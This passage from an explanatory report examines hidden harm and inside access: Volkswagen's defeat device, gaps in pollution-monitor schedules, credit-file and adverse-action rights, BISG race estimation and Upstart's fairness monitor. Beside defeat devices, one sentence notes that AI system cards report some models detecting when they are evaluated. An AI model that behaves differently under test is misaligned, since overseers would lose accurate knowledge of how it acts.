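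Earlier estimates of the damage were much smaller. Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health*, calculated that the extra emissions from 2008 to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 150. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen's Lack of Compliance*, estimated that one year's extra emissions would cause 5 to 50 deaths. Both teams estimated the extra emissions and then used models to predict deaths, while Alexander and Schwandt looked at recorded births.

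These results are hard to reconcile. About 24,000 American babies died each year in that period, so a rise of even 1% in infant mortality would mean about 240 more deaths a year, well above what the models predicted for people of all ages. Alexander and Schwandt argue that the older studies behind the models underestimate the harm because air monitors are sparse and measure exposure badly. They may be right, but a county comparison can also reflect other causes that nobody checked. The evidence that the exhaust harmed children is fairly strong, but the size of the harm remains uncertain.

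Estimates for Europe cover all manufacturers and are far higher, because diesel cars are much more common there. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute's *5,000 deaths anually from dieselgate in Europe* attributes about 5,000 deaths a year to diesel emissions above the limits. In *124,000 premature deaths in EU and UK so far* (2025), the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research organisation, estimated that cars it suspects of cheating had caused 124,000 deaths by 2025, or nearly 8,000 a year since 2009. ClientEarth, a group that brings environmental lawsuits, commissioned the work. CREA suspects the cars because their emissions are high, not because cheating has been proven for each model. According to *Nitrogen-Dioxide Remains a Valid Air Quality Indicator*, scientists still disagree about how much of the illness near roads is due to nitrogen dioxide itself rather than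 other pollutants in traffic fumes.

By 2019 Volkswagen had paid about $25 billion in fines to the US government and compensation to owners of the cars. Owners only had to show which car they had bought, but parents whose baby was born underweight would have found it very hard to claim anything. If Alexander and Schwandt's estimate is right, the chance that the cars had caused any particular low-weight single birth in those years was about 1.7%.

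### Air monitors that run one day in six

A test can also be recognisable because its date is known in advance. Under the Clean Air Act, many US air monitors run only once every six days, on a fixed schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data and found that the air around these monitors was significantly dirtier on the days they were off.

Pollution on monitoring days differed from pollution on other days by an average of only 1.6%, according to Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021). But where officials retired a monitor, pollution on the old monitoring days rose to match the other days, which suggests that polluters had been responding to the schedule. The gaps were largest in parts of California, Montana and southern Texas, among other places, and the worst-affected counties tended to have wood product factories or mines, according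 to the American Economic Association.

Cities may have contributed to the lower pollution on monitored days. Zou found that they issued more air quality warnings on those days, and that the drop in pollution was largest when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard. A warning that leads people to drive less is useful on any day, but a city that saves its warnings for monitored days does more to improve its compliance record than to protect its residents' health.

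Choosing the sampling days at random would make the schedule harder to exploit without requiring more samples. It would help less where the local government runs the monitor, since its staff would still know the date and could switch the instrument off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors for a tendency to shut down when local officials forecast bad air, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. The practice does not appear to be common, but random dates would not have prevented it, so those monitors also need an independent operator.

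### Tests that are harder to recognise

For cars, the obvious remedy is to vary the test. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes reliance on a single test cycle as a major weakness, because software only has to recognise one pattern. The paper also sets out a way to detect cheating by driving almost, but not exactly, as the official test prescribes. The idea is that a small change in driving should cause only a small change in emissions:

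if |v′(t) − v(t)| ≤ κᵢ at every moment t, then |E′ − E| ≤ κₒ

Here v is the official speed and v′ the altered one, E and E′ are the emissions from the two drives, and κᵢ and κₒ are the largest differences allowed. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports a trial on a diesel car. When the car was driven at speeds within 14 km/h of those in the old European test, its nitrogen oxide emissions rose from about 180 to 584 milligrams per kilometre, or 3.24 times as much. It emitted less carbon dioxide than in the official test, so it had probably burned less fuel, and harder driving is unlikely to explain the increase in nitrogen oxides. Another altered drive changed the nitrogen oxides by only 24 milligrams, so a tester may need to try several altered drives.

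Regulators and manufacturers have to agree on the two tolerances in advance, and a generous κₒ would let a cheating car pass. Road tests avoid part of this problem by measuring emissions in the conditions that matter. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) explains that the European Union responded to the scandal with a Real Driving Emissions test. The EPA began screening for cheating devices a week after it accused Volkswagen. Road tests are less repeatable than a laboratory cycle because traffic and weather vary. There is therefore a good case for keeping the fixed test to compare models and using road tests to check that its results hold.

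In system cards, AI developers describe how they tested a new model. Recent ones report signs that some models can detect when they are being evaluated.

An examiner with inside access can also read the software. US rules already required Volkswagen to declare any device that changed the emission controls, and *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) quotes the EPA's finding that the company had neither described nor justified the switches. Contag and colleagues had to get much of their documentation from car enthusiasts who trade it online, whereas a regulator could demand it directly. The regulator would still have a lot of code to search, since an expensive car can contain 100 million lines. Contag and colleagues knew roughly what to look for because other people had already measured the exhaust on the road.

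## Credit files and the right to be told why

American law entitles people who are refused credit to read their credit file, dispute what is in it and learn why the lender refused them, so they don't have to hunt for documents as Contag and colleagues did. This is a limited form of inside access, meaning access to a system's records, data, code or staff as well as its decisions. It exposes factual errors fairly well, but it explains much less well what a scoring model did with the facts.

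### From a payment history to a refusal

A credit bureau collects records of people's borrowing and sells them to lenders. Three bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, cover the whole United States. The *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, says the three bureaus hold files on about 200 million people. About 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and public sources supply the records voluntarily. A file lists a person's accounts, unpaid debts that have gone to collectors, public records such as bankruptcies, and "inquiries", which are requests to see the file.

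The bureau has to decide which records belong to the same person. Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped, so the bureau will accept a record with the wrong number if the other details match well enough. This makes files more complete, but it can also put one person's debt in another person's file.

A scoring model then turns the file into a number. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, describes a very simple one that starts at 800 points and takes off 25 for each late payment or inquiry. Suppose an applicant's file shows four late payments and three inquiries:

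score = 800 − 25 × (4 + 3) = 625

The lender requires a credit score of 650 and refuses her. One of the late payments on her file belongs to a stranger with a similar name, but she doesn't know that.

Before 1970 she would probably never have found out. Lenders at first relied on written accounts of a person's creditworthiness, and by the 1960s Fair Isaac was assigning points to credit histories. Under either method, no federal law gave her the right to see the file, to know that a bureau had supplied one, or to learn the lender's reasons.

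### Three laws and one refused applicant

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people access to the information in their credit files and a right to dispute it. It also required a lender that refused someone because of a credit report to name the bureau that issued the report. Since 1996, the companies that supply records to the bureaus have also had to investigate disputes and correct their mistakes.

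The second law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, prohibits discrimination in lending. Congress amended it in 1976 to give refused applicants the right to a statement of reasons, known as an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give its specific, principal reasons. These must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

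In 2003 Congress added a right to a free report every year from each national bureau, so people no longer had to wait for a refusal before checking their files at no cost. The applicant with the stranger's late payment would use these rights as follows:

| Step | What she learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| She receives the notice | The lender's main reasons, such as late payments, the name of the bureau and usually her score | Which payments counted, the score she needed and how the lender treated other applicants |
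| She requests her file | Every account the bureau lists under her name, including one she never opened | What the lender learned from other sources, and what the other two bureaus hold |
| She disputes the account | That the bureau must send her evidence to the company that supplied the record | How carefully anyone there will look at it |
| The bureau finishes its investigation, normally within 30 days | Whether it has deleted, changed or kept the entry | Why the files got mixed up, and whose else did |

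An applicant's copy of her credit file may not match the report the lender saw. The FTC notes that a bureau sometimes sends a lender a report on the wrong person, or one containing somebody else's information. The applicant could then find nothing wrong in her own copy.

If the supplier can't confirm the account, the bureau must delete it. The bureau can restore the account only after the supplier certifies that the information is accurate, and it must tell her that it has done so. If the supplier confirms the record, she can add a short statement giving her version, which a later lender might not read.

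Suppose the bureau deletes the stranger's late payment. Without it, she would have scored 650 on the day she applied and got the loan. But the lender has no duty to reopen its decision, and her application has added a fourth inquiry to her file. If she applies again straight away, she will score 625 under the simple model and the lender will refuse her again. Real models usually deduct much less for an inquiry, but she still has to submit a new application.

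When a lender refuses a borrower after reviewing her rental history, her rights also depend on how it obtained the record, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Pasquale observes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require disclosure of the data behind many kinds of algorithmic lending. Colorado will close part of this gap on 1 January 2027, when banks there must start showing customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and letting them correct it (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

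### A thousand people check their files

Congress ordered the FTC to find out how common errors like hers are. Its contractors recruited 1,001 people by letter, and a trained associate reviewed each person's credit reports with them, 2,968 in all. The associates encouraged participants to dispute any mistake that might affect their scores. The bureaus investigated as usual, and Fair Isaac rescored the corrected reports.

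Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26%) disputed something in their credit reports. The bureaus changed at least one report for 206 of them (21% of all participants), and the scores of 129 (13%) changed, mostly by less than 20 points. But 52 people (5.2%) moved into a better risk tier for car loans, so they could probably have borrowed more cheaply. The 5.2% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the same share held for all 200 million people with files, about ten million would have been in the wrong tier.

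Only 3.9% of the people invited took part, and those who suspected a mistake may have been more likely to accept. The FTC found that participants and people who had not responded were similar on most factors that affect credit scores, so it expected any bias to be modest.

A bigger difficulty is that the FTC counted an error as confirmed only if the bureau changed the report, so the figures depend on the bureaus' own investigations. The bureaus changed nothing for 56 of the 262 people who filed disputes, and changed only some of the disputed items for another 109. If every dispute had been justified, 363 reports would have had a different score instead of 211. But bureaus also delete entries that suppliers fail to confirm, so some of the confirmed errors may have been correct entries. The study also could not show how many people had scores that were too high, because participants tended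 to dispute only entries that hurt them.

The credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, took a different view of the same results in *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*. It cited a finding that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers file disputes. This is poor evidence of accuracy, because when people had help reading their reports, the share who filed a dispute was more than six times the top of that range.

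### Six million complaints

People can also complain about a bureau to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025, or 88% of all complaints it received. Total complaints doubled in a year. The most common problem was incorrect information.

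These figures are not a count of errors. One person can complain about four companies in a single session, and the CFPB says credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI agents have all added to the volume. Some complaints probably challenge real debts in the hope that the credit bureau will delete them. Still, companies reported giving some relief other than money, such as correcting a report, in 40% of the report-related complaints the CFPB sent them, or roughly 2.1 million complaints.

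Credit bureaus and the people who complain about them often disagree about whether there was an earlier dispute. When complainants had the chance to say whether they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau, about 90% said they had, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). Between 2024 and mid-2025, Experian confirmed an earlier dispute about as often as complainants reported one, but Equifax did so in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. The CFPB also found replies that a bureau had sent, almost word for word, more than 1,000 times. By the end of the period, all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to answer.

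The CFPB overhauled its complaint system in June 2026. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency blamed credit repair firms and influencers. Consumer advocates have objected to making people go to the credit bureaus before they complain to the CFPB. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by Americans for Financial Reform, says nothing in the law that created the CFPB requires this. The regulator needs a way to separate real complaints from mass-produced ones, but an extra step is harder on someone acting alone than on a firm that files thousands.

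### Where the reasons on the notice come from

The phrases on an adverse action notice, such as "too many inquiries", come from standard reason codes. With a points model, a lender can derive them by comparing the applicant with other people on each factor:

gap = average points of the comparison group on that factor − applicant's points on that factor

The reasons given are the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below the average for a comparison group. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods, including comparison with all applicants and comparison with those who only just passed, and the choice can change which reasons she is given. Suppose the average applicant has two late payments and two inquiries. The applicant, who has four late payments and three inquiries, has lost 50 more points than average on late payments and 25 more on inquiries, so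 late payments come first. Now suppose that people who only just passed average four late payments and two inquiries. Compared with them, she has no gap on late payments, so her notice will mention only inquiries. Both notices accurately report the result of their comparison, but the second gives her no reason to look for the stranger's late payment.

In a points model, each factor has its own separate effect on the score. Machine-learned models can also respond to combinations. Suppose a model takes off 60 points if an applicant has both a new job and a new address, and nothing for either alone. Which one was the reason? A common answer is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. For two factors it is

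φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(0)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

Here v is the change in score when the model uses the applicant's real values for the listed factors and typical values for the rest, and v(0) means typical values for everything. For the new job this gives ½ × 0 + ½ × (−60) = −30, and the new address gets the same. Neither factor would have lowered her score without the other, so changing either one would have restored all 60 points. The notice would list both, as though each had lowered her score by 30 points.

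A model can also use too many factors for a notice to cover. Pasquale imagines a lender that trains its model on 500 data points per person, including groceries, music playlists and websites visited. If all of them had equal influence, the four reasons on a typical notice would account for less than 1% of the result. Influence is never that even, but four reasons can still leave out most of what moved the score. Some accurate reasons would be useless to the applicant, who wouldn't know what to do about a playlist that lowered her score. The lender in Pasquale's example deletes a record of fifty visits to a news site in one day because it looks like a glitch, and a notice wouldn't normally mention the deletion.

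A lender could avoid much of this by choosing a model that simply adds up its factors, and a strict rule on reasons would encourage it to. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders owe specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for the lenders to identify those reasons accurately. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that in many circumstances lenders could not rely on ticking the nearest phrase on the regulator's sample form.

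The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said that guidance should reduce the burden on companies. It also said it was cutting its enforcement back to what the law requires, since states and other federal agencies could act.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine, reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, which says that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific, accurate reasons. Liput may have confused this with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which has a very similar number and content.

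Either way, the duty remains, because it comes from the act and from Regulation B. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notice. The main change removes a test for group-level discrimination, which the next section covers. In November the advocacy group Better Markets said that new AI guidance from another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ignored the fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

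Less enforcement matters a great deal here because an applicant can't tell a true reason from a convenient one. If the notice lists "length of employment" but the model relied on her shopping, she will see nothing odd. Someone else has to compare the notice with the model, because she has no right to.

### Two European rulings

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, focuses on automated decisions instead of credit files. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When a company makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice settled much of how these rules apply to credit scores.

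The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would be entitled to an explanation only from the bank, which could not give one because SCHUFA held the information.

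This closes an obvious loophole, but national courts must still determine, as a question of fact, whether a bank's staff weigh the score against other evidence or simply follow it. The bank may say they weigh it, but the applicant can't observe whether they do.

The second judgment, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused an Austrian customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had already found that the company had not explained itself properly, and the remaining question was what a proper explanation would contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the answer:

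- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.
- If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

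The second item would be a real improvement for the American applicant. From "With one fewer late payment you would have passed," she could learn how close she was and where an error would matter, which she can't learn from "late payments" alone. This works less well for a model with hundreds of factors, since many changes might have reversed the decision and the company can choose which to mention.

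The last item may prove more important. It lets someone with inside access check the company's explanation on her behalf, which neither the notice nor the credit file does in the United States. But she has to bring the case first, and few people would go to court over €10 a month.

### Who has to find the error

All these rights leave the work to the affected person. She has to open the letter, order the file, recognise the mistake and prove it, and she may be the person least able to do so. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, told the Senate that consumers are often in the best position to judge whether their reports are accurate. Mithal was right about debts that aren't theirs, which they can recognise better than anyone else. But they have to look at the report first, and the participants in the FTC's study had a trained associate to help them.

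The best answer to this objection is that a dispute helps more people than the one who files it. Once the bureau deletes the stranger's late payment, every lender, landlord or insurer that later buys the file gets more accurate information. A supplier that discovers its own mistake must also send the correction to the bureau. Pasquale adds that unions, journalists and campaign groups have used individual requests for data to expose practices that nobody could have seen from one case.

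This is true, but the benefit is uneven. People rarely report mistakes in their favour, so disputes mostly correct the ones that hurt them. Correcting individual files also doesn't show how a lender treats one group compared with another, which requires pooled records. Others learn from disputes only if somebody collects and publishes them. Outsiders could once read people's written complaints in the CFPB's database, but in August 2026 the agency said it would stop publishing them, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. The credit bureau can also delete the stranger's late payment from one woman's file and keep the matching rule that put it there, so the next person with a common name will have to find the same kind of mistake.

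## Testing lenders for discrimination no applicant can see

Even a truthful adverse action notice describes only one applicant, so it can't reveal differences in how a lender treats groups. A lender may truthfully tell an applicant that it refused her because of her short employment history, but the notice won't show whether that factor predicts repayment well in other groups and badly in hers.

American investigators have looked for such differences in mortgage data that lenders must report by law, in the experiences of paired testers with matching finances, and in lenders' own files.

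### Mortgage records that anyone can read

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most mortgage lenders to report their applications and loans to federal regulators. Since 1990 the reports have included each applicant's race, sex and income. They are the most comprehensive public source on the US mortgage market, according to the *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. Anyone can use them to compare how often a bank approves Black and white applicants with similar incomes.

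The public version leaves out credit scores to protect privacy, so a journalist who finds a gap can't tell how much of it credit history explains. Regulators see the scores and can check. Many applicants also decline to give their race.

The act covers only mortgages. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race, so that they can't use it against applicants. As a result, the lender's files usually don't record race, which an investigator needs to know to test for discrimination.

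### Two testers, one branch

In a paired test, a fair housing group recruits two people of different races and assigns them equivalent incomes, debts and savings. They visit the same bank separately, ask about the same loan and write down what happened. A Black tester may find the loan officer pleasant and learn only from her partner's notes that he offered the white tester a lower rate. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that a tester could sue a property company that had lied to her about vacant flats, even though she never meant to rent one.

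One pair proves little, because loan officers are inconsistent. Suppose only the white tester gets an invitation to apply in 15% of pairs, and only the Black tester in 10%. With the same error rates as in the earlier lending example, the number of pairs needed to detect this five-point difference is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (0.15 + 0.10) / (0.15 − 0.10)² = 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 785

That means 1,570 visits by people whom somebody has to train and pay.

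Testers also have to stop before the formal application, since lying on one is a federal crime, so they never reach the stages where the lender uses its scoring model. Even if they could go further, a model that ignores names and addresses would give two identical files the same score. It might still rely heavily on factors that put one group at a disadvantage, and no matched pair would reveal this. Paired testing is good at catching biased loan officers, but testing a model requires the lender's files.

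### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Regulators can demand those files, but outside mortgage lending they usually have to estimate each applicant's race. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods to produce a proxy for the race the applicant would have reported.

Let r be a racial group, s a surname and g a small area such as a block. Bayes' rule gives

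P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / P(g | s)

The census does not publish P(g | r, s), the share of, say, Black people named Smith who live on a particular block. BISG assumes that within a racial group surname has nothing to do with address, and uses P(g | r), the share of the whole group living there. Because the probabilities for all groups must add up to 1, the estimate becomes

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

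where the sum runs over every group r′.

Suppose an applicant's surname gives even odds between groups A and B. Her block holds four in every million members of group A and one in every million of group B. The estimate that she belongs to group A is

(0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 2 / 2.5 = 80%

The fourfold ratio compares the share of each group's national population that lives on the block, so the block need not be mostly group A. If group B is four times as large nationally, the block has equal numbers of each group. The estimate is still 80%, because a surname held by equal numbers of each group nationally is then four times as common within group A.

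The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) uses the surname Smith to show how race can be estimated from name and location. About 22.2% of Americans named Smith are Black. California has 11.9% of American adults but 6.0% of the country's Black adults, so the estimated probability that a Smith in California is Black falls to 16.6%. In practice, the agency uses much smaller areas than a state.

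The assumption about surnames and addresses often fails, for instance when relatives with the same name live near each other. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) add that errors in the estimate often correlate with the outcome being studied, such as insurance prices.

### How wrong the estimates are

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from people who had stated their race. When one Black and one non-Black applicant were picked at random, the Black applicant had the higher estimated probability of being Black 95% of the time. BISG was much less accurate at sorting people into groups. Only 39% of the 11,871 Black applicants had an estimated probability of 80% or more. A cut-off of 50% would have identified 60% of the Black applicants, but 27% of the people it labelled Black would have been non-Black.

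Critics found worse results for BISG, which the CFPB used in a 2013 case that the car lender Ally paid $98 million to settle. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2015) cited internal memoranda in which the method identified only about 19 of every 100 Black applicants. An industry-commissioned study, described by the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, found that the method overstated racial differences in interest paid for Black borrowers by 87%.

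The CFPB answered the first kind of criticism by using the probabilities directly, without a cut-off. This avoids labelling anyone, but it can badly understate a gap. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain the problem with two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The analyst knows only where each applicant lives.

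In their example, a lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The table adds a second lender, which approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B wherever they live. It gives the gap in percentage points that an analyst would find by three methods:

| Lender | True gap | Label everyone by the local majority | Weight by probability | Regress on probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
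| Decides by neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Decides by race | 20 | 8 | 3.2 | 20 |

Weighting counts each applicant in the rich neighbourhood as 70% A and 30% B. Regression looks for the two group approval rates, a and b, that would produce the neighbourhood totals. For the second lender these totals are 54% and 46%, so

0.7a + 0.3b = 0.54 and 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.46, which gives a − b = 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.20

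Weighting gives the right answer when race affects approval only through the neighbourhood, and regression does when the neighbourhood has no effect of its own. An analyst would notice a gap of 250 points, which is impossible, but a smaller error of the same kind could pass for a real result. The 3.2 from weighting is more worrying, because it makes the lender that discriminates directly by race look almost fair.

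Tests on real data also show large understatements of racial disparities. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) used North Carolina's voter file, which records race. Black and white voters' rates of Democratic registration differed by 54.6 points, but the usual BISG method estimated the gap at 24.1. Their correction, which assumes that surname is unrelated to party registration among people of the same race in the same area, estimated it at 48.5. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) used surnames without addresses and accounted for applicants' incomes. On partly simulated Los Angeles mortgage data, this cut the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 points to 2.2. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer work for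 Stratyfy, a company with a commercial interest in such methods.

Better prediction also helps, though the newer tools still make many errors. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) report in *STRATA* that, in a sample of southern voters, BISG labelled 28.0% of non-white people as white. Their own model, which is commercial, reduced this to 17.8%.

Lenders can also shrink the gap that BISG measures by approving white people whose names and addresses suggest they are Black, as Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*. They studied applications for small-business loans and used the owners' LinkedIn photographs as a second measure of race. Lenders approved Black applicants 2.3 percentage points less often when race was judged from the photographs, but only 1.3 points less often when it was estimated by BISG. This difference is consistent with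 lenders exploiting BISG, but ordinary errors in BISG would also shrink the gap, so the figures don't show that any lender did this on purpose.

BISG is good enough for a regulator to use in choosing which lenders to examine more closely, but too weak to establish the exact size of a gap. The best remedy would be to ask applicants their race and keep the answer from whoever decides on the loan.

### An outside monitor at Upstart

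Upstart runs an online lending platform that uses machine learning to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early, using data that include where they went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the finding.

That December the two of them and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to have a monitor test the model. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), all three accepted the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor, and Upstart signed the contract with it. The firm would choose its tests after consulting all three. Upstart therefore had less control over its monitor than the Gujarat factories had over their auditors. Two organisations also represented borrowers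 in the process, though borrowers had chosen neither.

Relman Colfax and two analytics firms had much fuller access to the model and its data than the advocacy group did. Safeguards for confidential information made the work much slower than an internal review. Relman Colfax's *Fourth and Final Report of the Independent Monitor* (2024) describes two main tests.

The first test was whether any variable predicted repayment solely or largely because it correlated with a protected trait such as race. The monitor found no good evidence of this for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not rule out that the model combined several harmless variables into a proxy for race.

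The second test compared outcomes, using estimated race:

adverse impact ratio = protected group's approval rate / comparison group's approval rate

If the ratio was below 0.90 and chance was an unlikely explanation, Upstart was supposed to look for a fairer model. The monitor found such a disparity for Black applicants. The threshold is stricter than the 0.80 common in employment cases, but the biased lender in the earlier example would still have passed, because it approved 55% of one group and 60% of the other, a ratio of 0.92.

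The gap did not by itself mean that Upstart had broken the law. Disparate impact, a rule's disproportionate harm to a protected group whether or not anyone intended it, has a three-step legal test:

1. Does the model harm a protected group disproportionately?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, would a less discriminatory alternative still serve that need?

The monitor assumed that Upstart could satisfy the second step, because lenders have good reason to predict repayment. It then searched for other versions of the model and found one that would probably have been workable and reduced the disparity. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended a procedure for choosing future versions.

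### How much accuracy a fairer model may cost

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how accurate an alternative model must be. Suppose the current model scores 80.0 on some measure of accuracy, with a margin of error from 79.2 to 80.8, and a fairer model scores 79.6. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score falls within the current model's range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the models directly. If both models rate the same applicants, much of the random variation cancels out, and the difference of 0.4 might have a range of only 0.2 to 0.6. Upstart would then conclude that the fairer model is less accurate.

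Upstart had the better statistical argument, since a direct comparison detects smaller differences. But a real difference can still be too small to matter. Developers also choose the current model for its high accuracy score, so nearly every alternative will look slightly worse. The monitor warned that if Upstart insisted on equal accuracy, it would rarely or never adopt a fairer model, and the testing could become "window-dressing".

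The monitor's estimates of the business effects were mixed. The alternative predicted default about as well as the current model, but default was only part of what Upstart predicted. Upstart said the investors who fund its loans are very sensitive to accuracy. Some lenders instead accept any loss of accuracy too small to make them rebuild a model for ordinary business reasons. This standard seems the most sensible of the three, because a lender can hardly call a loss intolerable if it ignores the same loss elsewhere.

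Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. Before the testing began, it had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. But the monitor could not impose its standard, and the arrangement ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved. Upstart had proposed offering some borrowers lower rates through a special purpose credit programme, which US law allows for disadvantaged groups, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the proposal.

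### For and against disparate impact rules

A rule against disparate impact is well suited to hidden harm because nobody has to prove what a lender intended. A machine-learned model has no intentions, and its developers may not know that it disadvantages anyone until they compare its results across groups. If the law covered only deliberate discrimination, an investigation of Upstart could have ended when the proxy test found nothing, and the lower approval rate for Black applicants would have had no legal consequence.

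Lenders reply that they did not create the inequalities in their data. Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide problem "driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Relman Colfax says it often finds significant gaps in credit models, so many lenders would come under suspicion at the first step of the test. Loans also hurt borrowers who can't repay them. The second and third steps largely address these objections by letting a lender keep a model that causes a gap if no fairer model would meet its needs. But that protection depends on a clear standard for accuracy, and Upstart and its monitor could not agree on one after more than a year.

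Another objection is that the rule makes lenders think about race. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued New Jersey over a state disparate impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This has some force, since a lender has to estimate applicants' race to compare two models. It would be much stronger if the lender then scored people differently by race, but a lender choosing between two models that both ignore race still scores every applicant the same way.

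### US lending rules after April 2026

The CFPB sided with the critics and, on 22 April 2026, published amendments that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July. The agency also stopped using such statistical analyses to enforce the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The changes follow a 2025 executive order against disparate impact enforcement.

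The CFPB bases its case on the wording of the act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The agency interprets that phrase as not covering a policy's unintended effects (KPMG, 2026, *CFPB Final Rules*). It also noted that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate impact claims under every discrimination law (Winthrop & Weinstine, 2026, *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*). Courts may read the act differently, and since 2024 they no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued on 29 October to overturn the amendments (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

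Deliberate discrimination remains illegal for every kind of loan. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages. The amendments therefore matter most for car loans, credit cards and personal loans, where investigators also have to guess applicants' race.

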